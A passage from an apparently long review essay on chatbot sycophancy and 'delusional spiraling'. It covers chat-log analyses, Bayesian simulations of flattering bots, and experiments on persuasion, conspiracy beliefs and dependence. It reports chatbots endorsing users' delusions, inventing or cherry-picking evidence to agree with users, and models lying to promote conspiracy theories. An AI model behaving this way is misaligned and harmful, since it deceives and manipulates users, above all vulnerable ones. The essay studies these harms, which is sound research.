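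Participants vary widely around the average. If the chatbot's baseline and its self-influence are both one standard deviation above average, it settles at about 96% even when the user never endorses a delusion. Both values were estimated separately for each participant, so they partly reflect the subjects that person talked about and the character they had given the chatbot. A self-sustaining spiral is therefore possible in this model, but only with a participant who is atypical even of this group.

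By the same calculation, a user who endorses a delusion in every message has about a 50% chance of endorsing one in the next message if the chatbot never does, compared with 72% if the chatbot endorses them too. If the model's causal assumptions are correct, the chatbot's agreement affects what the user says next, but the user's own earlier messages affect it more.

### Better prediction and cause

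Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot influences the user by removing that pathway and fitting the model again. In this reduced version, the chatbot echoes the user but has no effect on them, as it would if the harm came entirely from the user. The full model gave the labels in the logs a higher probability than the reduced one did, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988.49. If the full model's three extra parameters were useless, the statistic would exceed about 16 only once in a thousand times.

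Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the statistic doesn't measure the size of the chatbot's influence. With 180,921 user messages, even a slight improvement in prediction makes the statistic enormous. On average, including the chatbot's influence raised the predicted probability of a user message's actual label by less than 1% in relative terms.

The test relies on an idea that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. One series "Granger-causes" a second if the first series' past helps to predict the second better than the second's own past does alone. Causes come before their effects, so a real influence should normally improve prediction in this way. But a shared cause, such as the week of bad sleep imagined earlier, can produce the same improvement.

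The subject of the conversation can also be a shared cause. Suppose someone splits their time equally between two subjects. Each party endorses a delusion in 5% of messages on one subject and 50% on the other, and neither party influences the other. The user's next message will endorse a delusion 46% of the time after a chatbot message that endorses one, and 21% of the time after any other chatbot message. The chatbot's message helps predict the user's only because it indicates which subject they are discussing.

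Mehta and colleagues account for the user's own earlier messages, which helps. But a few recent messages are an imperfect guide to the subject, so the chatbot's messages can still add information about it. Their baselines differ between participants but not between one participant's conversations, so someone who asks about recipes in the morning and cosmic awakening at night has one baseline for both. A steady subject also looks much like slowly fading self-influence, because both can produce long runs of delusional messages. Fitting a separate baseline for each conversation would be a good test of how much influence remains, though it would not account for a subject that changes halfway through.

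### Labels that depend on their neighbours

The labels are also a problem because Gemini could see the three previous messages when it labeled each one. It was instructed to judge the message itself and use earlier ones only to clarify its meaning, but many messages are unclear without their context. If the chatbot has just announced that the user can travel faster than light and the user writes "yes, let's do the next step", Gemini may label the reply a delusion because of what the chatbot wrote. The two labels would then be linked even if the user was only being polite.

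When the parties take turns, the three messages before a user's message are the chatbot's last two and the user's last one. According to the fitted model, 82% of the chatbot's total influence on the user occurs within this three-message range, as does 95% of the user's influence on the chatbot, but only about a quarter of each party's influence on itself. Shared context could therefore explain much of the influence between the parties, but much less of their influence on themselves. Relabelling a sample of messages without context would show how much this affects the results.

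Ordinary labelling mistakes are common too. Mehta and colleagues report that about a quarter of the chatbot messages and a third of the user messages labelled as delusional were not delusional according to most of the human judges. Moore and colleagues found matching figures in a check that used only 20 messages for each label. The human judges agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random mistakes usually make an influence look weaker than it is, but mistakes that depend on the neighbouring messages can create the appearance of an influence that isn't there.

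The logs also make the wrong party look responsible for some messages. When the user with the ritual message pasted it into a new conversation, the chatbot's own words appeared as the user's. Because the model resets all influence to zero at the start of a conversation, it would treat anything that followed as the user influencing the chatbot. ChatGPT's exports also include replies that a user rejected by asking for another, but the researchers had to choose one path through each conversation. If a user regenerated a sceptical reply until the chatbot agreed, the analysis would probably contain only the agreement, and the user's choice would look like the chatbot's behaviour.

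### People who were not in the sample

The 19 participants came forward because something had gone badly wrong, and the researchers kept only logs with delusions, so the sample can't show how often chatbots have this effect. *Who's in Charge?* found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of ordinary conversations with Claude, and signs that a distortion had occurred in 0.048%.

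The selection may also exaggerate the influences. People who had the same conversations but ignored the chatbot's flattery would have had no reason to join a support group. And most of the known messages involved GPT-4o, which reinforced delusions far more often than the newest models did in Transluce's tests, so the values estimated for the chatbot may be out of date.

An experiment with ordinary users suggests the opposite. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. Two of the models had been trained on people's preferences and were half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale. Yet users behaved much the same with all four. They disclosed slightly more about themselves to one of the trained models (an average score of 2.63, compared with 2.48 for the untrained one), but were no more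 likely to praise it or treat it as a companion. Kirk and colleagues conclude that user behaviour is "largely a property of the person, not the model".

The same people used every model, so differences between people can't explain this result. That makes it better evidence about cause than the chat logs. But the conversations lasted only about five turns, the models differed only a little, and about 90% of users received the lowest possible score for flattering the chatbot, which left little to compare. This result is compatible with the chat logs if a chatbot's influence on a user is small in each exchange but adds up over weeks, or if it is small for nearly everyone and large for a few.

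### The pathway that remains in doubt

These problems don't affect all four pathways equally. The user's messages and the chatbot's own are both in the context, so we know without a statistical test that both can influence the chatbot's replies. Only the size of the influence is uncertain, and researchers can measure it by rewriting one message and letting the chatbot answer again. People's beliefs also almost certainly carry over from one message to the next.

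Belief reinforcement is different because a person can read a reply and ignore it. This pathway matters most for deciding between the three views. Without it, *b* would be zero and there would be no loop, so a chatbot could echo a delusion for months without making it worse. On their project's website, Mehta and colleagues summarize their results as "consistent with feedback loops of delusion", which is fairer than the paper's claim to have found the first quantitative evidence that such loops can form. The logs weaken the case that the chatbot has no effect on the user, but a shared subject and context-dependent labels could explain at least some of the link.

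The chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as the users did. This finding is more reliable because it doesn't depend on an assumption about cause. Removing a quarter of the chatbots' labels and a third of the users' to allow for false alarms leaves shares of about 21% and 10%. Part of the gap may be due to length, since a long reply has more room for a delusional sentence than a short question does. Even so, the gap casts some doubt on the idea that chatbots merely reflect what users tell them, because users in these logs read delusional claims more often than they wrote them.

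Mehta and colleagues say it would be unethical to run the decisive experiment, in which researchers would vary a chatbot's behaviour and see who became delusional. Researchers can still run similar experiments on beliefs that people can safely hold or give up.

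## Whether a careful reasoner can be misled

Belief reinforcement may not require a gullible user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington, simulates a user who draws the mathematically correct conclusion from every reply, given what she assumes about the chatbot. She can still become almost certain of something false.

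### One round of the conversation

The simulated user is considering a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but she starts undecided, at 50%. In each round she voices an opinion, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so. The simulated chatbot, or "bot", then finds two pieces of evidence, such as headlines about a new vaccine study and about a child's reaction to a flu shot. It reports one of them, and she revises her belief.

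Each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, that vaccines are safe, and a 40% chance of pointing to the falsehood, that they are dangerous. If vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by the ratio of the evidence's probability if they are dangerous to its probability if they are safe. For a misleading headline, this ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so her odds move from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or 60% confidence in the falsehood. An accurate headline then divides the odds by 1.5 and returns her to 50%.

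Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic if the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds, since she might then act on it, for example by cancelling a vaccination. A confidence of 99% means odds of 99:1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, she gets there once she has seen 12 more misleading headlines than accurate ones, even if no single headline is very persuasive.

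Even evidence from an impartial bot occasionally misleads a careful person. The bot reports one of its two headlines at random, so 40% of its reports are misleading. The chance that misleading reports will ever outnumber the others by 12 is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

### A bot that invents evidence

A flattering bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. It doesn't favour either answer. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of rounds in which the bot flattered from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points, and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. In the remaining rounds, the bot was impartial. Even when the bot flattered in only 10% of rounds, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. When it always flattered, half the users spiralled.

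The share is half because a bot that always flatters and invents gives replies that have no connection with the truth. The user ends up certain of one answer or the other, depending mainly on the opinions she happened to voice early on. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) rebuilt the simulation with 50 rounds per conversation and got similar results. In that version, 44.5% of users spiralled when the bot flattered in 80% of rounds, and 50.6% did when it always flattered.

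To test whether false evidence alone could explain these results, without flattery, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invents evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every setting. If this bot always invents, misleading and accurate reports are equally likely, and the chance that misleading ones outnumber accurate ones by 12 at some point within 100 rounds is about 23%. Both bots fabricate everything, so the difference between this and the flattering bot's 50% is due to the feedback loop, in which the user's opinion determines the evidence she sees next.

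### A bot that tells only the truth

Companies can reduce fabrication by having a chatbot look up sources and cite them. To test whether this is enough, Chandra and colleagues simulated a flattering chatbot that can choose which of its two pieces of evidence to present but can't change them. Spirals were less common with this chatbot, but their rate still rose as it flattered more.

Ghosh and colleagues object that this work uses only heuristic arguments and case studies to explain how conversations turn into spirals. For the truthful bot, one can calculate a tipping point from the simulation's settings, although the original study does not include this calculation.

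Suppose the bot always flatters. When the user voices the falsehood, the bot needs at least one misleading headline among its two. It lacks one only if both are accurate, which has a probability of 0.6² = 0.36, so it shows her a misleading truth 64% of the time. When she voices the truth, it shows her a misleading headline only if it has nothing else, with a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. Let *q* be her confidence in the falsehood, which is also how often she voices it. The chance of a misleading report is

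0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) = 0.16 + 0.48*q*.

Each misleading report moves her one step towards the falsehood, and each accurate one moves her a step back. Her average movement per round is the chance of a misleading report minus the chance of an accurate one:

average push = 0.96*q* − 0.68.

The push is zero when *q* is about 71%. Below this tipping point, the conversation tends to correct her, and above it, it tends to make her more certain of the falsehood. She crosses the tipping point when misleading reports outnumber the others by three.

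At *q* = 50% the push is −0.2, the same as an impartial bot's. In a test with undecided users, this bot would therefore report misleading evidence no more often than an impartial one. It becomes more misleading only once the user starts to lean towards the falsehood.

If the bot flatters in only a share *f* of rounds, the average push is

*f*(0.96*q* − 0.68) − 0.2(1 − *f*).

Even for a user who is certain of the falsehood (*q* = 1), this is positive only if *f* is above 0.2/0.48, or about 42%. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 17% for the inventing bot.

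| Share of rounds with flattery | Tipping point, inventing bot | Tipping point, truthful bot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 71% |
| 60% | 57% | 85% |
| 40% | 65% | none |
| 20% | 90% | none |
| 10% | none | none |

Without a tipping point, the conversation always pushes the user towards the truth on average, but a run of bad luck can still make them 99% confident in the falsehood. If the conversation could go on for ever, a truthful bot that flattered in 30% of rounds would eventually do this to about 3% of users, roughly four times as many as an impartial bot. One that always flattered would do it to about 15%. The simulations show extra spirals even at low rates of flattery because flattery below the limit makes a chance lean towards the falsehood fade more slowly, so the next piece of bad luck is more likely to add to it.

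Whether real chatbots are above these limits depends on what counts as flattery. Chandra and colleagues use a rough estimate of 50–70%, based on tests that Fanous and colleagues ran on several leading models in 2025. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a more detailed breakdown of those tests. The models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but only 14.7% of cases involved a model changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. The 58.2% figure is above both limits, and the 14.7% figure is below both. Neither figure exactly measures how often a chatbot selects its evidence to suit the user, which is the rate used in the simulation.

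### Users who know about flattery

The users so far believe that the bot picks its evidence at random. They reason perfectly from this false assumption, so they are rational in a weaker sense than "ideal Bayesians" may suggest. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated a user who knows exactly how the flattering bot works but not how often it flatters. She starts by considering every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and in each round she revises her beliefs about both the bot and the vaccines.

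Such a user gives less weight to agreement. Suppose she knows that an inventing bot flatters in half of its rounds. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot will agree with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if she is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if she is wrong. Its agreement should therefore change her odds by a factor of only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. A reply that contradicts her cannot be flattery, so it should still change her odds by the full factor of 1.5.

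This makes the warned user much safer than the naive one at every rate of flattery, but not completely safe. When flattery occurred in 10–50% of rounds, she fell into catastrophic spirals significantly more often with an inventing bot than with an impartial one. Her rate of spirals with the inventing bot declined at flattery rates of 60% and above.

Moderate flattery is the most dangerous because the user can notice heavy flattery. While she is undecided, an impartial bot supports her stated opinion about half the time, and a bot that always flatters supports it every time. An impartial bot would agree with her ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so she soon stops listening to the constant flatterer. A bot that flatters in 30% of rounds agrees with her 65% of the time, and over ten rounds an impartial bot could easily agree that often by chance. She therefore keeps treating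 the bot as a fairly good source, and some of what she accepts is flattery.

Truthful flattery is even harder to notice. Chandra and colleagues found that a truthful bot misled warned users more often than one that invented facts, and that its effect rose with the amount of flattery. They suspect that selected facts leave fainter statistical traces than invented ones, and their settings support this. A truthful bot that always flatters supports an undecided user's opinion 84% of the time when she voices the truth and 64% when she voices the falsehood, an average of 74%. A bot that invents facts would agree that often if it flattered in 48% of rounds, so even the most flattering truthful bot looks like a moderate flatterer.

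Chandra and colleagues compare the warned user's position to "Bayesian persuasion", a result in economics about a prosecutor and a judge. In one example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor can design an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Of every 100 defendants, it incriminates 60, half of them guilty. The judge convicts all 60, even though everybody knows how the investigation works and that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

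The comparison shows that knowing a persuader's strategy isn't a complete defence, but the judge in this example needs to be only 50% sure. When people with accurate assumptions are 99% sure of something, they are wrong about one time in a hundred. So a warned user who starts at 50% has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% confident in the falsehood, averaged over all the rates of flattery she thought possible. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because her assumption about the bot is wrong.

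The simulations offer a good deal of support for warnings, at least for users who can apply them perfectly. Konigsberg found that fewer than 0.2% of warned users spiralled, however often the chatbot flattered them, although those conversations were half as long. Chandra and colleagues reply that even small increases matter when there are so many users.

Real users may also not apply a warning as the simulated user does. Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe, both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them. They continued to spiral even though they already had the information a warning would give. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed flattery became more sceptical, but others thought it was valid or even welcome.

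### What a warned user tells other people

Konigsberg argues that warnings protect the user but not the people she talks to. In an extended simulation, the user finishes with an inventing bot and then talks for ten rounds with a listener who treats her as an honest source. When the bot had flattered in 80% of rounds, the listener ended up 9.8 percentage points less confident in the truth than after talking with someone who had used an impartial bot. Warning the user reduced this gap only slightly, to 9.4 points.

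Konigsberg attributes the result to the warned user's moderate opinions, which are biased but don't arouse suspicion, but the simulated listener never suspects anyone. More likely, the warned user has learned to distrust the bot, so she stays near 50% and has nothing useful to pass on. Her reports are then as likely to be misleading as accurate, and on average the listener stays undecided. Among naive users who have talked with a heavy flatterer, some are certain of the truth and others of the falsehood, so on average they tell a listener just as little. The measure doesn't distinguish misleading a listener from failing to inform one.

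Someone who depends on friends for information still loses something in either case. Restricting the bot to true evidence reduced the loss by about 85%, and when Konigsberg also warned the user, the loss was too small to detect. The two measures work better together because a warned user can learn from facts the bot has selected if she allows for the selection, but she can learn nothing from a bot that always invents its evidence.

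### An experiment with number rules

Batista and Griffiths of Princeton describe a milder form of flattery and test it on people. Their chatbot responds to a user's theory with an example one would expect to see if the theory were true. The user takes the example as independent evidence, although the chatbot chose it based on her theory.

They prove that such a chatbot does not change the average belief in each theory across many users. But individual users become more and more certain. If the average stays at 30% while everyone moves towards 0% or 100%, 30% of users must end up near 100%. Someone who starts out 30% sure of a theory therefore has a 30% chance of becoming certain of it, whether or not it is true.

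In the experiment, 557 people recruited online tried to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The task was a modified version of one that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason's participants proposed their own sets and mostly chose ones that fitted their guess. In this version, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied new sets. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, so the guess "increases by 2" was too specific.

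Batista and Griffiths assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot:

| Version | What it did | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed sets of even numbers chosen without regard to the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Showed sets that fitted the rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant, with no instructions about which sets to show | 11.8% |
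| Confirming | Showed sets that fitted both, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Default | Ran the task with no instructions about how to choose sets | 5.9% |

The default chatbot did no better than the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Average confidence also rose with both, by 9.5 points with the confirming version and 5.4 with the default. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming version and 56.8 with the random one. The confirming version misled people with accurate examples, much as the simulated truthful bot does.

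This experiment provides causal evidence about belief reinforcement, which the chat logs couldn't. The participants did the same task with different chatbots, and their confidence went up or down depending on which one they had. But they spent about five minutes on an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, and being too sure of "increases by 2" is very different from having a delusion.

Some of the comparisons are also weaker than they look in the table. The confirming and disconfirming versions did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule. The default version did significantly worse than the disconfirming one, but only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043). The largest difference, between the default and random versions, is statistically very clear, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. More people also dropped out of the random version before giving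 a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% for the confirming version). If most of those who left were stumped, the random version's 29.5% is somewhat too high, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

Somewhat surprisingly, random sets helped more than sets chosen to contradict the guess. A set such as 2-8-14 disproves "increases by 2" but still rises in equal steps, so it doesn't rule out some other wrong guesses. Random sets probably ruled out more of these at once.

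The default version may not have been flattering anyone. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible reasons for its behaviour, including that the model took a stated guess as a request for examples of it. The agreeable version, which was told to make people feel intelligent, did slightly better than the default, but the difference was about six people in groups of only about 100. If the choice of examples does more harm than the praise, training a model to praise people less would not remove the problem.

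### How much depends on the assumptions

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* criticises Chandra and colleagues' model for reducing complex beliefs to a single yes-or-no question and for assuming an idealised user. It adds that the model can't show how often spirals happen to real people. Chandra and colleagues present their user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a flattering chatbot, and don't claim that the model shows how often spirals happen. The usefulness of this limit depends on the conditions under which even the ideal user fails.

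This result depends on her starting undecided. If she began with 12% confidence in the falsehood instead of 50%, an always-flattering truthful bot would eventually take her to 99% only about once in a thousand conversations, no more often than an impartial bot would, because she would mostly voice the truth and the bot would flatter that. The model therefore explains how a suspicion becomes a firm belief, but not how someone comes to take an outlandish idea seriously. Few people who ask about pi think there is an even chance that they have discovered a new kind of mathematics. In Brooks's case the chatbot helped produce the idea, which a model with two fixed answers cannot represent.

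The results also depend on how the user expresses her beliefs. The simulated user voices each view in proportion to her confidence in it, but many people would state whichever view they thought more likely. If she did the same with a truthful bot that always flatters, the tipping point would fall from 71% to 50%, and the share of users who reached 99% would rise from about 15% to about 27%.

If the user instead tossed a coin in each round to decide which view to voice, the truthful bot would show her misleading evidence in 40% of rounds (the average of 64% and 16%), the same rate as an impartial bot. This would protect her even if she knew nothing about flattery, because her messages would no longer reveal what she believed. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a related test in which a user opens separate conversations, each leaning slightly toward a different view. If the chatbot gives conflicting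 evidence to suit each lean, it may be flattering the user.

This remedy works in the model because the simulated bot responds only to the user's latest opinion. Such a bot would have supported Brooks's doubts each time he raised them. ChatGPT reassured him instead, probably because of its self-influence, which the model leaves out. Arguing the other side within a long conversation may therefore help less than the calculation suggests, and doing so in a new conversation may help more. The bot's tendency to flatter is also constant in the model, but it changes with the user's satisfaction in an extension by Gallacher that Ghosh and colleagues describe.

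The simulated user has no source of information except the bot. If she also saw one piece of evidence that nobody had selected for each reply from the always-flattering truthful bot, the average push would change by −0.2 and the tipping point would rise from 71% to about 92%. With two such pieces per reply, there would be no tipping point. The always-flattering inventing bot is much harder to counter. Its tipping point disappears only with five or more pieces of outside evidence per reply, and few users check that many independent facts for every message they read.

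Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, mainly criticise earlier models, including their own, for leaving out outside influence. They simulate 1,000 people who each talk with a flattering chatbot and also influence one another. The average belief stays delusional, because each person's contacts are also influenced by a flattering chatbot. The average belief moves back towards reality when a few of the best-connected people become "teachers", who learn the truth at a steady rate and pass it on. With limited resources, a few well-connected teachers who learn quickly can do more good than many who learn slowly, provided that the teachers start out with a strong enough false belief.

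These results partly reflect how Ghosh and colleagues set up the simulation. They made people's own tendency to drift into the false view twice as strong as their tendency to leave it. The simulated teachers always move towards the truth and are never influenced by anyone else. Nobody in the simulation can stop listening to a teacher, whereas ChatGPT gave Brooks a reason to discount his brother's doubts.

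## How far people change in experiments

The number-rule experiment showed that a chatbot can change how sure people are of their answer to a puzzle. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to chatbots that discussed quarrels, politics, conspiracy theories or personal problems. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot.

Most of these researchers fix the chatbot's attitude with written instructions. In the two-variable model, such a trial gives a rough estimate of *b*/(1−*a*), the user's response to a steady chatbot. It doesn't measure the chatbot's response to the user, which the loop gain also depends on. A trial can therefore find a large effect on people without showing that a loop amplifies it.

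### A bias that grew inside a machine

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested a human–AI feedback loop in experiments with 1,401 people, although the AI systems were not chatbots. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65.3% of new sets.

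A new group of 50 people then did the task. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the network's and could change their own. Their first answers in each round drifted towards the network's bias, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of rounds to 61.4% in the last, and averaged 56.3%. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces, so they weren't copying.

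When people replaced the network in the chain, the bias did not grow. People also changed their answer more often when the network disagreed with them (32.7% of those rounds) than when another person did (11.3%).

The original bias was 3.1 percentage points. The network multiplied it by five, and the new group picked up 6.4 points, about twice the original. If every round worked this way, the bias would keep growing until it reached some limit. But Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the new group's answers, so they tested only one round, and the people who picked up the bias were not the people whose answers trained the network.

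The network amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were unreliable. People had judged only 63% of the sets correctly. When the researchers trained the network on nearly perfect answers with the same 3-point bias, it reproduced the bias without enlarging it. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time.

An accurate machine can improve people's judgement in the same way. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots was moving to the right, and practice with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their estimates by about 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two influenced them equally.

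### Being told you were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Compared with those who got the disapproving chatbot, those who got the endorsing one later rated themselves 1.0 point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends, and rated their chance of returning for similar advice 13% higher.

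The other 1,605 participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dilemma and read one reply. The effects were larger, perhaps because people hold their views less firmly when the quarrel isn't their own. Some were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. They trusted the AI less, but its reply affected their judgement just as much.

These figures compare endorsement with disapproval, so we can't tell how much the endorsing chatbot raised people's certainty and how much the disapproving one lowered it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made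 people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame isn't the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that the disapproving chatbot's criticism accounts for part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

### Flattery and political opinions

Flattery may have less effect on political opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in Britain rated whether feminism had "not gone far enough" (0) or "gone too far" (10). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told the chatbot to hold one of these positions or gave it none, and never told it to persuade anybody. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the chatbot was assigned that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when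 it was assigned that one. When it had no assigned position, people moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Another language model judged the chatbot to be sycophantic in 87–98% of the conversations, depending on the group. People liked the sycophantic conversations more and found them more persuasive, but sycophancy was not associated with any change of opinion. Frantzi and colleagues attribute changes of opinion to the arguments and conclude that flattery affects how a conversation feels.

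The evidence for this is limited, because the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random and almost everyone received it. If the groups were roughly equal in size, only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. The estimated effect of sycophancy was −0.05 points, with a 95% range of about −0.54 to 0.44, so the effect could still be as large as that of the "too far" instruction.

Flattery should also push people on opposite sides in opposite directions, and those shifts would cancel out in the average, so a better test is whether it moved people further in the direction they already leaned. The estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, and even the top of its range would mean a shift of only about a quarter of a point for someone at the end of the scale. Ten minutes of flattery probably didn't entrench these opinions much.

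Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned flattery at random. They had 200 people discuss three questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One question was whether a four-day working week should be standard. One version put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. Discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges. People changed their opinion rating in 36–39% of discussions with each version.

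This figure counts changes in either direction. About half of the changes with the accuracy-first version were away from the neutral point of the scale, compared with three quarters with the uninstructed version. Naveed and Fain did not test this difference. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the uninstructed one, but the overall test across versions narrowly missed significance after correction. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the two sycophantic versions no better than the uninstructed one, which was already quite sycophantic.

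Other results conflict on whether a chatbot's agreement strengthens people's views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's stated views. Its attempts to weaken views reduced people's confidence in them for up to 21 days, but its attempts to strengthen views had no detectable effect. Yet Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made attitudes more extreme. Even if agreement can strengthen political views, it doesn't do so reliably in one conversation.

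### Arguing people into and out of beliefs

Deliberate argument has clearer effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared chatbots with champion debaters and professional canvassers, in policy conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. The chatbots moved opinions about 5 points further than these experts did, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

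Studies disagree about how much the back-and-forth contributes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message the model had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that interacting with the AI, or tailoring its message to the reader, was much more persuasive than a single generic message. Even on the higher estimates, a fixed text would have produced about two thirds of the conversation's effect. A feedback loop can't explain that part, because a fixed text doesn't change in response to the reader.

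Conversation can also weaken false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking with GPT-4 Turbo durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a similar lasting effect in a study ADL supported. For *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US election. Conversations that answered each person's own claims reduced their confidence more than simply telling them the claim was wrong.

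The strongest believers changed their minds most. Their ratings also had the most room to fall, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time people give them, so this may not mean that they were easier to persuade. But it suggests that few of them were like user D, whose belief grows when the chatbot disagrees. In the feminism study, too, people who disagreed with the "not far enough" chatbot moved further towards its position than those who already agreed. People with delusions may well respond differently.

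Models can use the same skill to promote false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with models that argued for or against it. The models were allowed to lie, and they changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. People trusted AI more after a model had promoted the theory than after one had debunked it. A later correction reversed the harm. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

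Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. This result is more encouraging than the simulations in which a truthful chatbot misled its user by selecting facts. In those simulations, 40% of the available evidence supported the false conclusion, whereas a typical conspiracy theory probably has fewer true facts in its favour. A user's theory about their own family, like the hidden inheritance in Osler's example, may be harder to protect against.

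### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with 1,364 people in the United States. Participants assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long, about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm. One group used a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, a second used a neutral version, a third used a version that challenged their views, and a fourth had no chatbot.

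By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, which means a random user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a random user of the neutral one about 56% of the time. The researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

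Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants with a neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With a sycophantic chatbot the gap was only 0.13, and participants were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask people close to them. The researchers found no difference in the time people spent with others, so people don't seem to have withdrawn. They think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants who used it did not become more self-important or less intellectually humble.

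The chatbot's memory was wiped after every conversation, but people still felt better understood as the weeks went by, especially with the sycophantic version. The chatbot couldn't have been getting to know them, so the change must have come from the users. The effect might be larger with a chatbot that has memory.

### Companions and dependence

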